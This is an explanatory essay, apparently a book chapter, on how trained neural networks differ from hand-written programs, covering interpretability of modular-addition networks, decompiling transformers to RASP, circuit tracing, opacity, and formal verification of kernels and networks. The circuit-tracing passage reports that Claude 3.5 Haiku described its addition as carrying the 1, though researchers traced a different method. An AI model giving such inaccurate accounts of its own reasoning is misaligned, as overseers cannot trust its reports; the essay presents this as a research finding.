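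Smoothness does not rule this out. A small enough change to the input has a small effect, but a change too faint to see may not be small enough. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If someone changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the total, it rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.1. A network can therefore tolerate random noise very well and still fail when someone chooses the change deliberately.

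The same distinction between random and deliberate changes applies to code. More than a third of Schulte and colleagues' random edits did no visible harm, but someone who wanted to break the hand-written exclusive-or could do it by changing one character, the `!` in `!=`.

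## Understanding code and understanding trained weights

Someone who understands a program can predict what it will do with a new input, explain why, and find the right place to change it. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. People who use a spreadsheet every day can predict its results without knowing how the software calculates them, and a developer may find the line that causes a bug long before working out why. The exclusive-or network is small enough for one reader to have all three. That reader can predict that the output for (1,1) will be 0, explain that h2 cancels the 2 in h1, and turn the network into "or" by changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1.

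Source code gives a reader a lot of help. Names suggest what each value is for, modules narrow down where to look, comments record reasons, and the reader can often ask the author. In `if age >= 18`, the name suggests that the line checks whether someone is an adult. If a programmer renames the variable to `a`, the program works as before, but the reader has to find out elsewhere what the line compares with 18.

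Compilers normally discard comments and most names, so binaries, like trained networks, lack these aids to understanding. Security researchers can still reconstruct readable code from binaries, because comparisons, jumps and function calls survive compilation and show how the program is organised. A trained network has less of this structure. Networks with the same architecture perform the same operations in the same order, so a reader has to look in the weights for whatever distinguishes one from another.

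Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a trained network by studying its weights and the values it computes on the way to an output. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of doing this to how people make networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Addition modulo 113

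The trained network that researchers have studied most closely does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37, which is 150 − 113. A programmer would write this as `(a + b) % 113`.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out its method from the weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

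The trained network places each number on a circle. On the simplest circle, the numbers 0 to 112 would sit in order, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because 113 steps make a full turn. The network uses five circles, each with its own value of k, and consecutive numbers on a circle are k steps apart instead of one. The angle of the number a is 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn. Nanda and colleagues call the five values of k the network's key frequencies, and they are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

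For each circle, their account has three steps, with w standing for 2πk/113:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies the coordinates of a and b on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these into the coordinates of the sum. They follow two identities from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
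3. The output weights compare the sum with every possible answer c, using cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). For any given answer, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the weights can store them.

Each circle's score for answer c is therefore cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from its circles and outputs the answer with the highest total.

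For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 is 1,400, and removing twelve full turns of 113 leaves 44. The number 50 sits at 22/113, so the sum is at 66/113. The number 37 also sits at 66/113 and scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the right answer and two wrong ones score as follows:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
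|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 45 scores almost as well as 37 because the two are neighbours. A single circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would lead by only a tiny margin. With five circles, it is well ahead.

### Testing the account by ablation

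An account like this could fit the weights by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested it with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Programmers do something similar when they comment out a line to see what breaks. The trained network's error was 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for a network that guesses evenly among 113 answers.

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the error considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. The account also implies that the output weights use only ten quantities from the hidden units, two coordinates for each of five circles. Keeping only those ten halved the error, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric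 formulas raised the error by 3% and did not change the network's accuracy.

The account is incomplete, since it barely covers the other 79 hidden units and the five cosines leave 5% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained. But each test could have shown the account to be wrong, and an account this detailed can support a mathematical proof about what a network does.

The analysis also explained the grokking. The researchers measured how much the network relied on its key frequencies during training and found that it built the circular method between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Someone who watched only the outputs would have seen little change for thousands of passes and then a sudden improvement.

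### Clocks and pizzas

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven other studies that found the circles. Researchers have disagreed about the second step, in which the network gets from two points on a circle to their sum.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported a different method, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. To get the sum from the midpoint's direction, the network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which amounts to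 taking an absolute value, and ReLU units can do that easily.

The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different spacing mostly solves this. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4%.

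Zhong and colleagues identified the Pizza in some networks because the score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, a side effect that the Clock does not predict. When they isolated single circles in such a network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other.

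Two later papers, which share several authors, argue that the methods are not really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and a handful of frequencies together single it out. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found the same disc of midpoints in both. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found the two types almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally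 in practice". Their mathematical argument assumes that each first-layer hidden unit adds a wave that depends on *a* to a wave that depends on *b*, which is a close approximation for these networks.

The ablations of 2023 are consistent with this conclusion. A network that averaged points would also depend on a few frequencies, and removing them would damage it in much the same way. The tests therefore gave strong evidence for the circles and the final scores, but much weaker evidence for the step between them. Researchers were still arguing about the network's method almost three years later, even though it has one layer and its task takes one short line of Python.

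Two papers from 2026 study the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the frequencies in two-layer networks as voting on the answer, with the majority deciding, and traces each hidden unit's frequency back to its random starting weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports networks that got only 0.40% of answers right although their weights already contained the necessary waves in roughly the right positions. The researchers read off those positions and built an idealised network from them, which got 95.8% right. In that case, people could extract a working method from the weights before the network could use it.

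The way researchers analyse a network's weights can make its method look more complicated than it is. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier researchers had analysed the weights with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 is therefore the same as adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 − 7 = 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do, and its multiplication turns out to be addition on a circle.

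### Decompiling transformers into RASP

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one small network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated much of the process. Tracr compiles RASP programs into weights, and their method, released in February 2026, goes in the opposite direction. It starts from a transformer trained in the ordinary way and produces a program in a variant of RASP:

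1. It translates the whole network into a program with the same outputs. Each route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. The translation is exact only if a fixed scaling can stand in for layer normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers at each position.
2. It removes every part of the program that has little effect on the outputs.
3. Where possible, it replaces the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a library, such as "attend to positions with the same token".

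The first step produced a program of 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, and one of 56 lines for a one-layer network that does the same task. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that calculate how often each letter occurs and choose the most frequent one.

The program from a sorting network is less obvious. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes the smallest number, 4. It then repeatedly looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, which gives 9, 10 and 15, and stops when none is left. A programmer would recognise this as a relative of selection sort, a simple method that beginners often learn before mergesort.

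Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program made all the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Besides ordinary algorithms, they used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. They took the best network they could train for each task:

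| Type of task | Accurate on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Inaccurate on long inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithms that failed were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated letters. The parity network was right 93.9% of the time on short inputs but only 63.2% on the longest. The results fit an earlier conjecture that transformers work on longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. They are also some of the most direct evidence for the hypothesis that gradient descent finds programs, at least in small networks trained on a single task.

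Generalizing and being readable do not always go together. Five networks for formal languages stayed accurate on long inputs, but the method could not decompile them. For nested brackets, decompilation worked at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not at 3, which is hard to explain by anything in the task. The starting weights also matter. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, differing only in their starting weights, to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats. All ten handled long inputs, but the method decompiled only seven, into four different programs. In another task, it decompiled two networks that did not handle long inputs.

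Six networks were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. Huang and colleagues tried decompiling them again, this time comparing outputs only on short inputs, and succeeded with three. The other three answered short inputs correctly by some method that nobody has been able to write as a short program.

The published programs are only partly readable. Named operations replaced 34% of the operations that choose where to attend and 19% of those that transform each position separately. For the rest, a person has to study a table of numbers and work out what it does. The networks had at most four layers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because it learns from such varied text, though it might contain short programs for particular skills.

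### How far reading goes in large models

Researchers studying large language models have mostly explained single answers. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They train a substitute for part of the model. Only a few of the substitute's components are active at a time, and they often correspond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. The researchers then trace which components affected which others in producing the answer to one prompt.

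Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method they had traced. A model's own explanation is therefore a poor substitute for the comments in source code.

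The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. A successful trace could take a person several hours and explained one answer, whereas the formula for addition modulo 113 covers every pair of numbers.

In November 2025, a team at OpenAI described an attempt to make networks easier to read from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit has only a few connections to trace. One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In this circuit, one hidden unit detects quotation marks, a second distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type of the opening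 mark.

On simple tasks like this one, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team did not know how to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

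### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a complete search of a tiny network can produce too many explanations, so larger budgets would not solve every problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to outputs. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. Many different circuits inside it did this perfectly on their own, and each circuit had several consistent interpretations.

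They also started from the algorithm, taking two candidate methods for exclusive-or and looking for units whose values matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those values and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed this test perfectly, in more than one place in the network.

Three different descriptions of the exclusive-or network with hidden units h1 and h2 fit its values in all four cases. One is that h1 counts the ones and h2 corrects the count when both bits are 1. Another is that h1 means "at least one", h2 means "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". A third is that h1 already contains the answer, since it equals 1 exactly when the answer is 1.

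Decompiled code has a similar ambiguity, because many different source files can compile to the same binary. But for a hand-written program, the programmer wrote one of those files, and people treat it as the correct reading. A trained network has no original source to recover. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. That is reasonable for prediction but riskier for changing the network, because someone who disables one circuit may find that another still does the same job.

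It may be easier to tell whether two networks use the same method than to say what the method is. Sun and Toneva, who built the 600 networks that check permutations, developed a test for this. They alter the parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour to produce many variants, then compare the variants' internal values. They applied the test to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, which evidently complete the same sentences in different ways.

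### A microprocessor that neuroscience could not explain

Trained networks could still be programs even though people cannot read most of them, and a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording helps show why. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which is far more than neuroscientists can record in a brain and comparable to what researchers can record in a neural network.

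They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed in order to start. Calling one of these a Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading, because transistors do small jobs, such as part of an addition, and one game may happen to need a job that the others don't. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. None of the analyses produced a description of the chip like one an engineer would give.

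The failure came from the methods, as it did with modular multiplication, where a sensible analysis made an orderly network look disordered. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, which is also a form of ablation, but they had only a list of effects and no precise account to test. Ablation was more informative in the modular-addition network because Nanda and colleagues already had such an account.

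Huang and colleagues could not decompile three networks even on short inputs. These networks may use a method that the tools missed, or they may have no description much shorter than their weights, so the experiment does not show that unreadable networks contain programs.

### Explicit programs that nobody has read

A program can be written in explicit code that no one person fully understands. No single person knows all of the Linux kernel, for example. Its developers can still work on it because they divide it into parts with separate maintainers, and because a newcomer can read any part when necessary. Even people who know their code well often predict its behaviour wrongly, as with the Firefox patches that passed review but still introduced bugs.

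A more extreme case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days, so the computer had confirmed every step before anyone could have read them all.

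Five days after the release, a shorter version of 76,000 lines followed, which takes about 21 hours to read at the same pace. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported further computer checks that confirmed both versions. Every line of the longer version was explicit and had an exact meaning, yet mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true without reading the whole argument.

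Even a very short program can be hard to predict. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a simple loop can test. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loop adds up all the divisors of n and stops if the total is larger than H + e^H · ln(H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32, so the loop continues. A beginner could follow every line, but nobody knew whether the loop would ever stop until November 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that it never will.

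### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time, so the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Florian Boge and Paul Grünke, writing about simulations and machine learning in particle physics, call opacity fundamental if it would remain however much time and computing power people had, and contingent if it comes from people's limits or circumstances. They argue that simulations and machine learning have different kinds of contingent opacity.

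Anyone who knows Python can understand the line `int(x != y)`. The Linux kernel and the 17-million-line proof have contingent opacity because of their size. More time, more readers or a shorter version reduces this opacity, and a reader can usually understand any small part.

The opacity of a trained network is also contingent, since its weights and arithmetic are fully available, but reading more weights helps much less than reading more code. The modular-addition network has roughly 227,000 weights. At one per second, a person could read them all in under three days and would probably not discover that the network uses circles. The weights started to make sense once researchers thought to look for waves. No one knows whether similar ideas would explain everything a large model does. If some of its behaviour has no description much shorter than the weights, that part may stay opaque to people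 in practice, as would a program consisting mostly of an enormous table of arbitrary values.

Hand-written programs can also have this second kind of opacity. If a program's owners lose its source code, the binary may be almost as hard to understand as a trained network.

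## Specifying and proving what a program does

Nobody can prove a program correct without a specification, and some tasks don't have one. Sorting has a short specification with two parts. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This applies to any sorting algorithm, such as mergesort or quicksort, in any programming language. Without the second part, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification, and without the first, so would one that returns its input unchanged.

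Nobody has written a specification for recognising cats. It would have to define, in terms of pixels, which photographs show a cat, and anyone who could write that definition would have little need to train a network. Engineers use labelled photographs instead.

### What counts as a bug

If a sorting program turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, it has a bug, because it has lost an item, and that one input is enough to prove it. If a cat recogniser gets 97 out of 100 photographs right, the other three answers are mistakes, but it is less clear that they are bugs. Nobody promised that the network would get every photograph right, and usually there is no faulty line to repair. Engineers can set a target, such as 95% accuracy on unseen photographs, but this doesn't determine the answer for any particular photograph. The philosophers Angius and Plebe go further and claim that correctness does not apply to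 trained networks at all.

The code around a network can have bugs in the ordinary sense. For example, it might swap the red and blue values of each pixel before the network receives them.

A hand-written program can lack a specification too. The Python programs that looked for urgent messages by searching for words such as "today" had none, because nobody has defined urgency precisely. Some trained networks have at least a partial specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The networks take five measurements, including the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and give one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the system wrote down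 properties it should have. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is precise enough to prove or disprove, although the full list leaves the right advice open in many situations.

### Proving a loop correct

Parity is a good example of how to prove code correct, because a loop can compute it with the hand-written exclusive-or:

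`p = 0`

`for b in bits: p = int(p != b)`

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the value of p starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, which is right because there are three ones. The specification is that p ends as 1 if the number of ones is odd and as 0 if it is even. Testing cannot establish this for every list, because there are infinitely many. A proof can, with the help of a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here the invariant is that p is 1 exactly when the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones. The proof has three steps:

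1. Before the first pass, the loop has read no bits, so the number of ones is zero, which is even, and p is 0.
2. Suppose the invariant holds before some pass. If the next bit is 0, the number of ones stays the same, and so does p. If the next bit is 1, the number changes from even to odd or from odd to even, and `p != b` flips p.
3. The list is finite, so the loop ends. By then it has read every bit, and the invariant has become the specification.

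This short argument covers lists of every length. Nobody has a similar one for the parity network that Huang and colleagues trained, which was often wrong on long inputs.

In larger programs, the hard part is usually finding the invariants. Once someone has found them, a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) can check every step of the proof.

### The cost of verifying seL4

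seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code meets its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and that the proof takes 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 3,500 printed pages. The proof did not cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the machine. The whole project, including design and implementation, took about 25 person-years. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the group then worked, attribute 12 of these to verifying the kernel and 10 to building general tools, and estimate that repeating the verification would take 6.

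Testing had found 16 bugs in seL4. Verification found 160 more in the C code and about 150 in the design. It also found about 150 in the specification, so much of the work was finding out what the kernel should do.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), by researchers building a larger system on top of seL4, puts the cost of verification at about $350 per line of code, which is too much for most software. The effort also grows with the square of the specification's size. Later changes require more verification work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4, reply capabilities, took about a person-year of re-verification. It also quotes an old objection to verification, that a researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if only the program would stay the same for that long.

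### Proofs written by AI agents

AI agents are now reducing the effort these proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop a new proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The ratio for seL4 is 23, but the two are not really comparable, because the xv6 proof covers the compiled binary running on several processor cores and models the hardware in great detail.

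Rocq checks the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read it. But they planned the proof in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper.

The main theorem is much narrower than "xv6 has no bugs". If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, it guarantees that the system can respond only with "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. It doesn't guarantee that the system will respond, so a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy it. The researchers ruled this out by running xv6 and looking at the screen. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

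Because the proof is about the binary, it had to cover some code that no person would write. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360, which the compiler replaces with a division by 8, which is easy in binary, and a multiplication by a 19-digit constant, which has the same effect as dividing by 45. The multiplication works because processor arithmetic wraps around at a limit, here 2⁶⁴. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap around at 256, the constant would be 165. Multiplying 90 by 165 gives 14,850, and subtracting 58 × 256 leaves 2, which is 90/45. The method works only for multiples of 45, so the proof had to establish that the kernel never uses it on any other number. Rocq has confirmed that the constant gives the right result every time the kernel uses it, even though it looks as arbitrary as a trained weight.

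Agents do less well without expert guidance. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications, requiring both code and proofs. The best agent fully completed 27 projects. There were 10 others that no agent completed, even when it was given working code and had to write only the proofs. Success rates are higher on shorter tasks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in a standard benchmark. The system writes invariants and arguments for why loops end, then revises them if the verifier rejects them.

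People still have to decide what the agents should prove, and they make mistakes. One specification in Vero requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, it would allow a program that creates the account and deletes every other account. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand and let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. The proofs revealed several errors the reviewers had missed.

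Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents received a reference program and had to write a faster one and prove that the two always give the same results. They could replace the whole algorithm, as someone might replace a slow sort with mergesort. This method doesn't work for a cat recogniser, because there is no trusted program to compare it with.

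### Proving a network robust

Even without a definition of a cat, an engineer can require that a barely visible change to a photograph should not change the answer. This property is called robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues define it for a network f around a particular input x̂:

for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that the engineer chooses. Inputs within ε of x̂ must give outputs within δ of the output for x̂. For a classifier, the requirement is usually that all these inputs get the same label. The network that classified the altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon broke this requirement.

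Robustness covers infinitely many inputs, so trying examples cannot prove it. The exclusive-or network is small enough to show what can. Suppose x is between 0 and 0.1 and y is between 0.9 and 1. These are all the points within 0.05 of (0.05, 0.95) in each coordinate, and the output at that centre point is 1. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and works through the network:

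- x + y is in [0.9, 1.1], so h1 is in [0.9, 1.1].
- x + y − 1 is in [−0.1, 0.1]. ReLU turns the negative part into zero, so h2 is in [0, 0.1].
- h1 − 2·h2 is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

This proves that the output stays in [0.7, 1.1]. If the surrounding program treats anything above 0.5 as 1, this bound guarantees the right answer throughout the region. The true range is [0.9, 1], so the output always stays within 0.1 of 1, but interval arithmetic could not prove this.

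The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. Reaching 0.7 would require h1 to be 0.9 while h2 is 0.1. But h1 is 0.9 only when x + y is 0.9, and h2 is 0.1 only when x + y is 1.1.

A verifier can get the exact range by splitting the problem at the point where a ReLU unit switches on:

- If x + y is at most 1, h2 is 0, and the output is x + y, which is in [0.9, 1].
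- If x + y is at least 1, h2 is x + y − 1. The output is then (x + y) − 2(x + y − 1), or 2 − (x + y), which is also in [0.9, 1].

In each case the network reduces to a single linear formula, so the verifier no longer has to combine separate ranges. h1 didn't need splitting, because its input is positive throughout the region. But each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If all of them needed splitting, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

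Modern tools are designed to avoid most of the splitting by bounding each uncertain unit between two straight lines. Let z be x + y − 1, the input to h2. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, h2 is never above (z + 0.1)/2 and never below z/2. Substituting the upper line into h1 − 2·h2 gives x + y − (z + 0.1), which equals 0.9, so the output is at least 0.9. Substituting the lower line gives x + y − z, which equals 1, so the output is at most 1. These bounds match the true range, and finding them required no splitting.

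The result depends on choosing a good lower line. A flat line at zero is also valid, but it would give an upper bound of 1.1. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, chooses such slopes by gradient ascent (gradient descent, but uphill). It splits units only when the lines are not enough, which is nearly always the case in larger networks because some looseness remains.

### Rice's theorem and NP-completeness

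In theory, networks look easier to verify than code. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can answer a question about what an arbitrary program computes if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program sorts its input is one such question. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly if P stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A method that could always recognise sorting programs could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

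A computer can always determine whether a fixed ReLU network with a single forward pass satisfies a property, because the network has a finite number of on-off patterns, each of which gives a linear formula, and the computer can check the formulas one by one. But this may take far too long. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. It is easy to check that a given input breaks the property, but no known method always finds such an input, or proves that there is none, in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

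Encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network shows why. Each variable in the puzzle is 0 or 1, and the aim is to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if that condition fails, which happens only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition, the network can subtract their total from 1, and the result reaches 1 only if every condition holds. For each variable x, two more units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive for every fraction in between, so a second output can reject inputs that are not bits. A method that always determined quickly whether such a network has an accepted input could therefore quickly determine whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. Edoardo Manino built a benchmark of 100 networks for the competition from puzzles like this, half of which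 have no solution.

None of this makes networks easier to verify in practice. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a programmer who wants a proof of one particular loop can supply the invariant or rewrite the loop to make the proof simpler. Some agents in Vero simplified their proofs by replacing a difficult reference algorithm with a plainer one that met the same specifications. An engineer can also train a network to be easier to verify, but cannot decide what each unit should contribute to the proof.

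The theoretical difference in decidability has more to do with loops than with training. Properties of a hand-written program that has no loops and uses only sums and comparisons are decidable for the same reason as those of a ReLU network. A language model that can generate tokens indefinitely, with unlimited memory, is subject to Rice's theorem, just as Python programs are.

### The 2026 verification competition

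The annual competition for network verifiers gives the best picture of what the tools can do. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. That year's networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. In 2025, the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

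α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 93.8%. In 1,982 of these it proved the property, and in the other 1,182 it found an input that broke it. Its results on six of the benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Broken | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
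| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the original checks on the aircraft networks took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check. In 47 of the checks, the network can break the property.

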